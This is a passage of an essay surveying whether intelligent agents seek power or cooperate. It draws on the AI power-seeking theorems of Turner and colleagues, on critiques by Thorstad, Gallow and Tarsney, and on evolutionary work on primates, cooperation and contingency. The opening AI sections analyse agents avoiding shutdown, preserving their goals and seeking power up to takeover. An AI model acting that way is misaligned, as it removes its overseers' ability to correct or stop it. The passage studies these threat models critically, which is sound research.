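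For example, suppose the reward in each state is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. A state in which the agent remains shut down forever has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward, which averages 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two others has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

Power depends on which reward functions go into the average, so Turner and colleagues needed a way to say what holds for "most" goals without choosing a distribution. For any given reward function, they considered every version that results from changing which states carry which rewards. Suppose an agent can take a narrow action or a wide one, and the possibilities after the wide action include a copy of all those after the narrow action, with the states relabelled. If no other action leads to the same states, the wide action is optimal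 for at least as many versions as the narrow one. The wide action also tends to lead to more power.

Many models represent shutdown as a state that leads only back to itself. Turner and colleagues also proved that agents which maximise their long-run average reward tend not to end up in any one such state when others are available, and so tend to avoid shutdown. Their example is a moment in the video game Pac-Man when going left means immediate death. Going right is better under most reward functions because a living player can reach thousands of different situations, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's real scoring.

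These proofs matter to the dispute with Zador and LeCun because they assume nothing about ancestry. They do assume that agents act optimally, in a world with a finite number of states that they can fully observe. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner extended the work on power to policies that fall slightly short of optimal. "Most" in these proofs also means most shuffles, with each counted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are likelier than others, since designers usually try to specify good ones. They conjecture, but do not prove, that keeping options open leads to accumulating resources at the expense of others.

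### Objections from costs and from counting

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. Only the third would support a prediction of catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the other two. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

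Seeking power also has costs. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire might help him to pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, since he would rather have the time it would take. The small case shows how quickly a cost can matter. Suppose that the four values are uniform between 0 and 1, and that keeping three outcomes open costs the agent *c*. The best of the three has the probability density 3*m*², and once the agent has paid the cost, a best value of *m* beats A with probability *m* − *c*. Integrating from *c* to 1 gives the probability that the agent keeps its options open:

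3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4.

With no penalty, this is 3/4. It falls to almost exactly 1/2 if the penalty is a quarter of the gap between the worst and best possible values, and to about 0.27 if the penalty is half the gap. The agent would tolerate a larger penalty if many more outcomes were open, but never one larger than the whole gap.

Gallow then grants believers in instrumental convergence their most pessimistic assumption about AI, that an agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and asks what the agent would probably do. In a single decision between two acts, with no later choices to consider, it is as likely to prefer one as the other. Over a series of decisions, it tends to prefer acts that leave it more choices later. One of Gallow's examples is a game in which the agent can take today's prize or wait for another. With four prizes, this is the small case above. Gallow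 also found that the agent tends to leave less to chance and, in many decisions, to keep its present desires. It tends to keep its desires for a similar reason. If changing them would commit it to one outcome and keeping them would leave two open, the same counting gives a probability of 2/3 that it keeps them.

Gallow found no general tendency to seek survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. Having more choices can even conflict with staying alive. In one hypothetical game, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which offers the same decision again if the agent survives. An agent with random desires is more likely to start with roulette, because so many of its possible futures depend on surviving the first shot. It is also unclear whether removing humans would leave an agent with more choices, since other agents create decisions for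 it to make.

Gallow's agent has no particular wish to live, though, and a machine with a long-term project would rarely choose roulette. The example shows that keeping options open differs from self-preservation, but not that self-preservation is unlikely in machines with the kinds of goals people would give them.

Another difficulty is that the result depends on how we count outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that agents will tend to go there. The same problem arises in the small case if we divide outcome A into ten versions that differ only in which sheep the agent counts first. There are then 13 outcomes, and the probability that the open choice leads to the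 best one falls from 3/4 to 3/13.

The natural reply is that an intelligent agent would hardly care which sheep came first, so the ten versions would have almost the same value and we shouldn't draw their values independently. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply but notes that it gives up the method of counting. We would need to know something about what the agent cares about to decide which outcomes count as different, and the theorem was supposed to work without that knowledge.

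Thorstad also doubts that shuffling goals shows much about real agents. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a man who would rather rob her, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have become that man. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more shuffles that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Agents get their goals through learning. An agent might have to choose between outcome A and an option that leaves many other outcomes open. If training leads it to value A at 10 and each of the others between 0 and 1, it will choose A every time, however many others there are.

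Thorstad has weaker evidence on how far training can be trusted to do this. He accepts that training can instil the wrong goal, as when an agent that was supposed to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he thinks capable systems trained on a wide range of situations will make fewer such mistakes. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the problem when someone pointed it out, but a model may answer well in conversation and still act differently when carrying out a long task.

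Other philosophers question different steps. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nate Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts do not support its conclusion about the danger from machines. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that being rational about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, there is one less reason to expect machines to resist correction, although an agent might still keep its goals for other reasons.

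### A limited defence

The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answered Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. He assumes only that the agent maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes, and that we know nothing about which outcomes it prefers. His results do not depend on Markov decision processes or on rewards that accumulate over time. An agent has more power in a position that lets it bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome.

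Tarsney proved that if one position offers every lottery another does, plus some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this description, since a living agent can usually do nothing and get the same result as a dead one. So does free information, which an agent can always ignore. Money and computing power fit less exactly, and only to the extent that they help with every goal.

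Real choices usually involve giving something up, and then the options may have no clear ranking by power. One of Tarsney's proofs shows why, and four outcomes are enough to illustrate it. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the other three with 1/6. The table gives the expected utility of each position for two agents.

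| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't say which position an agent would choose without knowing which kind it is. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power avoids this problem.

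The ranking becomes clear again at the extreme, because an agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome for certain, so no other position can be better for it, whatever it wants. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining such power, unless their prospects are already very good without it or the attempt would set back their goals severely. In a world of many comparable agents, like the human world today, it may predict little. This fits both Bostrom's emphasis on a superintelligence without rivals and Zador's reply to Russell, which depended on humans being able to fight back.

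Even then, one agent's power need not come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody has lost anything. Power becomes partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones, and he leaves open whether training will make the systems safe. But he says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

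### What animals contribute to the argument

Zador and LeCun's argument relies more on evidence from animals than the theorems do. If they describe female elephants correctly, these animals are intelligent but don't strive much for dominance, which refutes the claim that intelligence must bring such striving. This matters because many fears about AI start from a picture of ambitious primates. But an agent without an instinct to dominate could still seek power as a means to its goals, just as people who don't enjoy paperwork still file tax returns. To rule that out, Zador and LeCun need their further claim that designers will give machines adequate safeguards, which the evidence about elephants and orangutans doesn't support.

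Believers in instrumental convergence use animals mainly as illustrations. The theorem of Turner and colleagues would remain true even if every animal on Earth were peaceful, and the existence of warlike species does not help show that the goals of AI systems resemble random draws. Having only one planet to study therefore makes little difference to the strength of this view. Its predictions depend on what goals the agents have, how much power is within their reach, and what they would have to give up or risk to take it.

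The two arguments support the same conclusion more often for extraterrestrials than for machines. Zador and LeCun trust machines because machines did not evolve. That reason would weaken if natural selection or something like domestication came to shape AI systems. Aliens presumably did evolve, so they might have a drive to dominate if they came from hierarchical groups. They would also have goals, along with any reasons to seek power that having goals creates.

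## The view that intelligence grows out of cooperation

Nobody could invent a language alone, and a child who grew up without other people would probably never learn to count or make a fishing net. Some researchers conclude that human intelligence is mainly the ability to think and learn with others, and that the rivalry Humphrey and Alexander emphasised mattered less. If so, any species that builds radio telescopes must first have become very good at cooperating.

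### Sharing a goal

The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks the decisive human ability is shared intentionality, which means forming a joint goal with someone and knowing that both of you hold it. Two people carrying a table upstairs each have a role, adjust to each other, and would object if the other left. Like humans, great apes can reason about causes, work out what another animal is trying to do, and judge their own chances of success. But on Tomasello's account, as *Human thinking, shared intentionality, and egocentric biases* describes it, they use these skills for their own ends, in competition with group mates.

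Tomasello traces the difference to how early humans got their food. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* suggests that they came to depend on foraging together, very likely starting around two million years ago. An animal that needs a partner to get food benefits when that partner is healthy, so helping the partner can be worthwhile even if the two are unrelated. Shared goals, and later language and teaching, would then have let each generation build on what the previous one knew.

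Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and colleagues (2007) tested part of this account in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children should have done better at everything if humans simply have more general intelligence, but at that age mainly at social tasks if humans are specialised for learning from others.

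The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach food. Children and chimpanzees each got about 68% of these trials right, and orangutans about 59%. The chimpanzees were better than the children at using the stick. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and understanding a gesture that showed where a reward was. Children got about 74% of these trials right, and both ape species only 33% to 36%.

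The comparison was not entirely fair to the apes. The experimenters were human, so only the children dealt with a member of their own species. The children had also been using language for about a year. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that studies of this kind compare Western European children with captive apes that grew up without European styles of social interaction, so upbringing might explain the gap. When Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, the monkeys did about as well as apes. The tasks may therefore be too coarse to detect some real differences in intelligence, including those between chimpanzees and children in physical reasoning.

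Good social skills could also have evolved for outwitting rivals. According to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, Tomasello responds that chimpanzees read others' intentions as well as humans do in competitive tasks and fall behind only in cooperative ones. If that is right, rivalry can explain the social skills we share with chimpanzees but not our advantage in cooperative tasks.

It leaves open why our ancestors took this path and those of chimpanzees did not. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* points out that natural selection can't look ahead. The advantages cooperation gives us now therefore don't explain how it began. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argues that the difference arose because human mothers had help raising their children, which favoured infants who were good at engaging other people. Tomasello has since acknowledged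 this idea.

### Selection for friendliness

Brian Hare, another member of the Herrmann team, argues that humans evolved through "survival of the friendliest". In his view, natural selection favoured people who were less aggressive and more tolerant, and tolerance made it easier to communicate and learn from one another. Researchers call this process self-domestication. Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, defines it as a reduced tendency towards reactive (hot-tempered) aggression that evolves without another species selecting for it. In ordinary domestication, people do the selecting by choosing which animals breed.

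Some of the best evidence that tameness can change social skills comes from foxes. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment in which breeders selected foxes only for tameness towards people. In 2005, Hare and his colleagues reported that young foxes from the tame line used human gestures to find hidden food as well as puppies did, and better than foxes from an unselected line.

Bonobos may have domesticated themselves in the wild. They separated from chimpanzees between about 0.9 and 2.1 million years ago, and their males are much less aggressive than male chimpanzees. Like many domesticated animals, bonobos have shorter faces and smaller teeth than their relatives, and are more playful as adults. One explanation is that bonobos had no gorillas competing for their food, so females could stay together and form alliances against violent males. Female bonobos gang up on aggressive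 males today, but nobody has found a way to test this explanation.

For humans, the evidence is mostly in bones and genes. Wrangham notes that faces became shorter, molars smaller and the sexes more alike from about 315,000 years ago, the age of the earliest known fossils of our species. Humans also differ from Neanderthals in genes that affect the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that may link tameness to changes in the face. Direct evidence about fighting is weaker. About 5% of skulls from both Neanderthals and early modern humans show injuries, and hunting accidents could have caused many of them.

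Friendliness probably did not make the human brain large, since domesticated animals usually have smaller brains than their wild relatives. Bonobos have smaller brains than chimpanzees, and human brains have shrunk somewhat in the last 30,000 years. Cooperative challenges also reduced brain size in González-Forero and Gardner's model. Hare's argument explains how people with large brains came to pool their knowledge better than it explains why their brains became large.

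### Intelligence by merger

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a much older pattern of cooperation in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. In a major transition, units that once reproduced separately come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Bacteria that began living inside other cells became mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy. Single cells joined to form animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed. The book also includes the step from primate groups to human societies with language.

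Cooperation came before intelligence in the sense that every animal brain depends on these transitions. A human brain contains tens of billions of nerve cells that no longer reproduce on their own, and each runs on energy from mitochondria, which descend from bacteria.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, takes the argument further in his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*. He treats intelligence as the ability to predict and influence one's own future. For a social animal, the hardest things to predict are other animals that are also making predictions. Animals that model each other well can divide up work and act as a larger intelligence. He regards human intelligence as already collective, and AI as a continuation of it.

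Some of Agüera y Arcas's evidence comes from a simulation in which he and his colleagues filled a computer's memory with thousands of short strings of random code. They repeatedly picked two strings, joined them end to end, ran the result as a program and split it back into two. For a long time almost nothing happened, but after millions of repetitions, programs that copied themselves usually took over, even without random mutations. He concludes that life becomes more complex largely by combining parts that already work, and less by changing one part at a time.

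The simulation shows that merging code can produce copying, which is far from intelligence. Trees went through many of the same transitions as mammals but never developed brains. Merging also doesn't end conflict. The trillions of cells in a wolf cooperate, but the wolf still eats deer, and ant colonies fight their neighbours. The smaller partner in a merger may also lose its independence, as mitochondria lost most of their genes and could no longer live outside the cell.

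### When helping pays

Biologists know a good deal about when cooperation evolves. In 1964 William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours a gene that makes its carrier help a relative. Let *c* be the number of offspring the helper gives up, and *b* the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, *r*, measures how much likelier the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. The gene spreads when

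*r* × *b* > *c*.

Suppose an animal gives up one offspring to help a relative have three more. If the two are full siblings, *r* is 1/2, so the left side is 1.5 and selection favors helping. If they are first cousins, *r* is 1/8, so the left side is 0.375 and selection does not favor it. The cousin would have to gain more than eight offspring for selection to favor the same sacrifice.

The cells of one body are normally genetically identical, so their relatedness, *r*, is 1, and selection favours any help that benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper. This is a large part of why the cells in a body cooperate. Cancer begins when a mutation leads some cells to multiply at the expense of the rest. Mitochondria and their host cells pass to the next generation together, so each does badly if the other fails, even though they were originally unrelated.

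Unrelated individuals who stay separate can still cooperate if they meet repeatedly. Let *R* be what each earns per round while both cooperate, *T* what a player earns by cheating a cooperative partner, and *P* what each earns per round once cooperation has broken down. After each round, there is a probability δ that they will meet again. If a cheated partner never cooperates again, steady cooperation is worth at least as much as cheating when

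δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

If a player who helps loses 1 point and the other player gains 3, then *R* is 2, *T* is 3 and *P* is 0, so the chance of another meeting must be at least 1/3. The players also need to recognise each other, remember what happened and care about later rounds. Intelligence should help with all of this, so the hopeful view leads to a prediction that researchers can test on people.

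### Sorting people by test scores

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, studied British university students. The students took a reasoning test based on visual patterns and returned two days later to play games for money. In the main sessions, higher scorers played only with other higher scorers, and lower scorers with other lower scorers. Almost none of the students guessed how they had been divided. Each student kept the same partner until a random draw ended the match, then started again with a new one.

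| Game | The players' problem | Difference between higher and lower scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, 75% chance of another round | Cheating pays now but can cost more later | Cooperation rose to 80–90% among higher scorers and stayed around 40% among lower scorers |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 50% chance of another round | The same, with less future to lose | Little: cooperation was low in both groups, except in one session of higher scorers |
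| Battle of the sexes with compromise | Abandoning a fair compromise pays slightly more now but can cost more later | Higher scorers compromised more often |
| Stag hunt | Both do best by choosing the joint option, and neither then gains by leaving it | None of any importance |
| Battle of the sexes | Each prefers a different outcome, so the fair solution is to take turns | Similar earnings, but higher scorers took turns more often |

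In the first prisoner's dilemma, higher and lower scorers cooperated at similar rates at first, but their rates diverged as they gained experience. Proto and colleagues found that lower scorers were more likely to cheat just after both players had cooperated. Cheating gained them 2 points immediately but usually lost them more later, and a few such lapses were enough to start long runs of mutual cheating. When the researchers mixed the groups, cooperation rose in both.

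The higher scorers were not simply nicer. In this game *R* is 48, *T* is 50 and *P* is 25, so cooperation is sustainable whenever δ is at least 2/25, or 0.08. Both versions easily pass that test. But it assumes a partner who is willing to cooperate, and anyone who cooperates with a cheat earns only 12 in that round. Suppose that a share *s* of partners cooperate until someone cheats them, and the rest always cheat. With a 75% chance of another round, a conditional cooperator earns an average of 48 per round against its own kind and 21.75 against a cheat, while a cheat earns 31.25 and 25. Cooperation pays when

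48*s* + 21.75(1 − *s*) > 31.25*s* + 25(1 − *s*),

which means that *s* must be more than about 16%. With a 50% chance of another round, the same calculation gives 38%. By the end of the shorter games, about 40% of higher scorers were using conditional cooperation and 60% always cheated, and the two strategies earned almost the same. Among lower scorers only 23% cooperated conditionally, so always cheating paid better.

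In a later experiment, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) showed some players their own test score and their partner's approximate score. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced the higher scorer's odds of cooperating at the start by almost 80%, or about 12 percentage points. In one version of the battle of the sexes, higher scorers more often insisted on the outcome they preferred. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that the higher scorers didn't trust a weaker player to understand the value of cooperating.

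These experiments support the claim that intelligence helps people cooperate when cooperation is in their interest. They can't show whether more intelligent species are more cooperative. All the players were humans with similar upbringings and the same evolved social feelings, and the differences in their scores were tiny compared with the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The researchers also chose the payoffs and ruled out force, so players couldn't use their intelligence to take a partner's money or lock the partner out of the room.

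### Friendliness enforced by killing

Wrangham raises the main objection to the hopeful view. He accepts that humans became less prone to reactive aggression, but thinks planned killing caused the change. He builds on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's execution hypothesis, in which men dominated by a bully joined forces to kill him.

In many small-scale societies, people have killed members of their own group who were persistently violent or selfish. Often the group agrees on the victim, and one of the victim's own relatives carries out an ambush. The agreement protects the killer from revenge, and surprise makes even the strongest fighter easy to kill. Wrangham argues that over at least 12,000 generations, hot-tempered men left fewer descendants, while people who shared, followed rules and cared about their reputations were safer. If he is right, planned killing selected for more of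 the cooperation that made it easier.

Chimpanzees also attack members of their own groups, so Wrangham needs to explain why this hasn't made them tamer. He reviewed 13 severe attacks on adult males and found little sign of planning. The top-ranking male was a main attacker in six cases and the victim in only three, and whoever led the attack generally kept or gained the top rank. Chimpanzees can plan raids on neighbours because any outsider can be the target. To attack a bully in their own group, they would have to agree on the target and on who would join in, which Wrangham thinks requires language.

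The historical claims are the weakest part of this account. Nobody knows how often people executed one another 300,000 years ago. Our ancestors would also have had to develop sophisticated language before self-domestication began, while Neanderthals did not, and Wrangham knows of no explanation for that difference. Others think that better self-control, women's choice of gentler partners or the exclusion of bullies from the group could have made humans less aggressive. Wrangham replies that a dominant male could have taken food and mates by force unless others were prepared to kill him.

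### Generous at home, hostile abroad

In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), Choi and Bowles suggest that kindness within groups and hostility between them may have evolved together. In their simulation, each person is either altruistic or not, and either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them ("parochial"). Altruists give up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members of their group share equally, so each altruist gets back less than a tenth of what they gave up. Tolerant people gain from peaceful dealings with tolerant people in other groups. Only parochial altruists fight, because parochial people who aren't altruists won't risk their lives for the group.

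Each generation proceeds as follows:

1. The simulation pairs up 20 groups. If the tolerant shares of two groups are *t*₁ and *t*₂, they meet peacefully with probability *t*₁ × *t*₂ and are hostile otherwise.
2. A hostile meeting becomes a war with a probability equal to the difference between the groups' shares of fighters. Evenly matched groups therefore rarely fight.
3. In a war, each fighter on either side has a 14% chance of dying. The side with more fighters either wins or draws, and if it wins, many of the losers die too. Children of the winners take the places of the dead.
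4. Survivors share the benefits that the altruists produce and have children in proportion to what they earn. A quarter of each group then moves to other groups.

Suppose that 60% of one group are fighters and 30% are tolerant, while 40% of another are fighters and 50% are tolerant. The chance that a meeting between them is hostile is 1 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 85%. The shares of fighters differ by 0.2, so a hostile meeting has a 20% chance of becoming a war, and the overall chance of war is 17%. In a war, the stronger side wins 60% of the time and otherwise draws. When it wins, about half of the losers who survived the fighting also die.

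Choi and Bowles ran the simulation for 50,000 generations, starting with a population in which nobody was altruistic or parochial. The population spent most of its time near one of two states. In the peaceful state, most people were tolerant and selfish, and only 4% were parochial altruists. In the warlike state, about two-thirds were parochial altruists, and three-quarters of meetings between groups were hostile. About 3.6% of the population died in war each generation, less than a third of the rate that Choi and Bowles cite for early humans. The population could switch from one state to the other in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

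Neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders did well by itself. Altruists who wouldn't fight made sacrifices to help others and got little in return, while hostile people who wouldn't fight lost the benefits of trade. The two traits could spread together because groups with many fighters usually fought groups with fewer, so the gains from victory went mostly to other fighters and their children. Most fighters would still have had more children if they had stopped fighting.

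Choi and Bowles's simulation shows that a species could become generous and warlike through the same process, so generosity among aliens would not be good evidence that they were safe to meet. It doesn't prove that human kindness needed war, because it left out help between close relatives and repeated dealings between individuals, which can both favour cooperation without fighting. Choi and Bowles also had no evidence that genes like those in the simulation exist, and they note that teaching and experience can override hostility to outsiders.

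Relations between the groups in the peaceful state depended on trade, and trade is harder to rely on when one side is much stronger. Visitors from another planet would not be our relatives, so *r* in Hamilton's rule would be zero. Reciprocity could still work, but only if they lost something when we stopped cooperating. If they could take what they wanted, *P* would be at least as high as *R*, and cooperation would not be worth more than cheating even if they were certain to meet us again. Unless they already cared about our welfare, we would need to offer something they couldn't take by force, such as knowledge or willing help.

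## The view that one history supports no general claim

People who argue about rivalry, power and cooperation mostly assume that we can learn about minds elsewhere from life on Earth. Sceptics object that if evolution could easily have gone another way, chimpanzee raids and the helpfulness of human children might be accidents of Earth's history.

### A sample of one

Cleland thinks the N = 1 problem is more than a point of logic about small samples, because *Is a General Theory of Life Possible?* (2013) concludes that there is positive evidence that life on Earth may be unrepresentative. She explains that biochemists have established that life could have differed from ours in significant ways at the molecular level, and that astrobiologists have explored how metabolism and reproduction might work with elements other than carbon.

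Mariscal (2014) points out in *Universal Biology* that before Darwin, people who believed in spontaneous generation, the idea that living things regularly arise from non-living matter, could treat each kind of organism as a separate test of a general claim. Because all known life shares a common ancestor, those millions of kinds count as a single test.

Cleland imagines a scientist who has to work out what all mammals have in common by studying only zebras. The scientist might choose hooves and stripes, and dismiss mammary glands because only half of zebras have them. Anyone who studies intelligence only through humans has a similar problem. We talk, form alliances and fight wars, but we don't know which of these come with intelligence and which are peculiar to us.

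In the *Introduction* (2019) to her book on universal biology, Cleland calls it premature to conclude that biology can never be universal. She thinks a convincing general theory will have to wait until scientists find life with a separate origin.

### Replaying the tape

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that even a second run of Earth's own history would turn out differently. His 1989 book *Wonderful Life* discusses the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed in British Columbia about 505 million years old. Charles Walcott, who discovered it, placed its animals in groups that still exist, but later researchers decided that many belonged to extinct groups. Gould argued that nothing had guaranteed which groups would survive. If all the survivors' limbs had been suited only to water, there might be no mosquitoes, bees or pretty flowers today.

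Gould asked readers to imagine rewinding the history of life like a videotape and playing it again. He doubted "that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again", even in a million replays. In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) note that he sometimes used this image to mean that identical starting points could lead to different outcomes, and sometimes to mean that a slight change at the start could alter everything that followed.

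Neither idea settles whether intelligent beings tend to be aggressive. If replays of evolution never produced humans but often produced other toolmakers that fought their neighbours, Gould would be right about *Homo sapiens*, but intelligence might still usually come with aggression. A sceptic therefore has to argue that behaviour depends on accident as much as anatomy does.

Gould also made general claims. Mariscal reads him as holding that chance matters more than the ability to adapt in determining which lineages succeed, and that a lineage's past limits what it can become. Those are claims about how evolution works anywhere, so Gould can't have thought that one history supports no general claim.

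### Rules that evolution can break

The philosopher John Beatty extends the argument to general claims. In *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* (Beatty, 1995), he argues that every generalisation about living things either follows from mathematics, physics or chemistry, or describes an outcome of evolution that could have been different. He concludes that biology has no laws of its own.

Beatty explains what a law is with an example philosophers often use. No solid sphere of gold is a hundred metres across, and neither is any solid sphere of enriched uranium. The uranium sphere is impossible, because a chain reaction would start long before it reached that size, but the gold one is possible. Beatty thinks generalisations in biology are like the one about gold, true but not necessary.

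A trait that natural selection made common can become rare again if conditions change. Beatty's stronger point is that evolution can produce different results even from the same starting point and under the same pressures. Useful mutations arise in no fixed order, and a problem often has several good solutions. For example, thicker fur, a burrow and a larger body all help an animal keep warm. A larger body loses heat more slowly because it has less surface for its volume. Populations of a warm-blooded species tend to have larger bodies in colder places, a pattern called Bergmann's rule, but the rule has many exceptions.

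Social problems can have several solutions too. Female bonobos join forces against aggressive males, while human groups, if Wrangham is right, agreed to kill their bullies. Chimpanzees do neither reliably. If such close relatives deal with bullies so differently, we can hardly predict what an unrelated species would do.

The philosopher Elliott Sober (1997) agrees with Beatty that evolution has no empirical laws, meaning laws we could learn only from observation, but argues that it may have laws we can establish by reasoning alone. Hamilton's rule about helping relatives is a good candidate, because it would hold on any planet where its conditions occur. But we can't learn from such a law whether those conditions occur.

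### Twelve populations of bacteria

Gould wrote of his replay that "we can't possibly perform the experiment". The biologist Richard Lenski had started a small version in 1988, the year before Gould's book came out, by founding 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, where it grows back over six or seven generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later.

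All 12 populations evolved faster growth, larger cells and higher fitness, a measure of how well they reproduce in these conditions. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, a typical population's fitness rose by about 70% over 50,000 generations, and the fitness of two populations typically differed by only a few percent. Mutations often affected the same genes across populations, though rarely at the same points in the DNA. Half the populations evolved much higher mutation rates.

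The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't grow on when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, some cells in one population gained the ability to use it, and that population grew several times larger. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) reported in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that none of the other 11 populations had gained this ability after 30 years.

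The change might have come from a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time in any population, or it might have depended on earlier mutations. To find out, Zachary Blount and his colleagues revived cells from 16 points in the population's history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only in replays that began with cells from generation 20,000 or later, which suggests that it depended on an earlier mutation.

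According to Blount and colleagues, later work explained much of the delay. The ability to use citrate would have been slightly helpful in the original ancestor, but cells that were quickly getting better at using glucose would have outcompeted any that had it. Those improvements then made citrate use harmful. It became slightly helpful again after further mutations, some of which seem to have helped the cells feed on acetate, a waste product. By then, large improvements had become rare, so the first weak citrate users survived long enough to improve.

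Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, object to treating the evolution of citrate use as a great rarity, because *E. coli* can evolve it within 12 to 100 generations when researchers select for it directly. The replay results still hold for the conditions in Lenski's flasks, but this shows that a trait can look like a freak accident in one environment and evolve readily in another. The same could be true of intelligence or warfare.

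History can also matter very little. In another experiment, researchers took bacteria from each of the 12 populations after 2,000 generations and gave them a different sugar, maltose. At first the bacteria differed greatly in how well they grew on it, but after 1,000 generations most of that difference had disappeared. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies and found that similar populations usually evolve in similar ways, but that selection is less able to make populations alike the longer they have been apart and the more their environments have differed. Aliens would share no ancestor with us, so these experiments give little reason to expect them to resemble us closely.

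Species may evolve different solutions to the same problem. Woodpeckers and aye-ayes (a kind of lemur) both dig grubs out of dead wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks and aye-ayes their fingers. If behaviour follows the same pattern, intelligent species might all be good at getting what they need without sharing our mixture of fighting and trading.

### What theory can reach

Mariscal thinks the N = 1 problem is a reason for caution but not for giving up. In his chapter of *The Impact of Discovering Life Beyond Earth* (2015), edited by Steven Dick, he argues that all life faces certain problems, such as resisting radiation, passing on inherited information accurately and managing energy. If a problem has only a few possible solutions, some of the same solutions should appear wherever life exists.

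One of his examples is the geometry of a cell. A cell takes in food through its surface but uses it throughout its volume. A sphere of radius *x* has a surface of 4π*x*² and a volume of (4/3)π*x*³. If each unit of surface can take in at most *k* units of food per second, and each unit of volume needs *m*, the cell can feed itself only when

*k* × 4π*x*² ≥ *m* × (4/3)π*x*³,

which simplifies to *x* ≤ 3*k*/*m*. Doubling the radius makes the supply of food four times larger but the need for it eight times larger, so at some size the cell starves. This is true on every planet, although *k* and *m* depend on the cell's chemistry and surroundings. Mariscal applies the limit only to "unassisted" cells, since a cell with a folded surface, for instance, could grow larger.

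Beatty would call this geometry, not a law of biology. Mariscal replies that it still lets us know something about life we have never seen. He looks for other such claims by examining what justifies them. Nearly all life on Earth uses the same genetic code to turn DNA into proteins. The usual explanation is that our common ancestors already used it, and that changing it later would have garbled many proteins at once. This explanation relies on an event in Earth's history, so we shouldn't expect aliens to have the same code.

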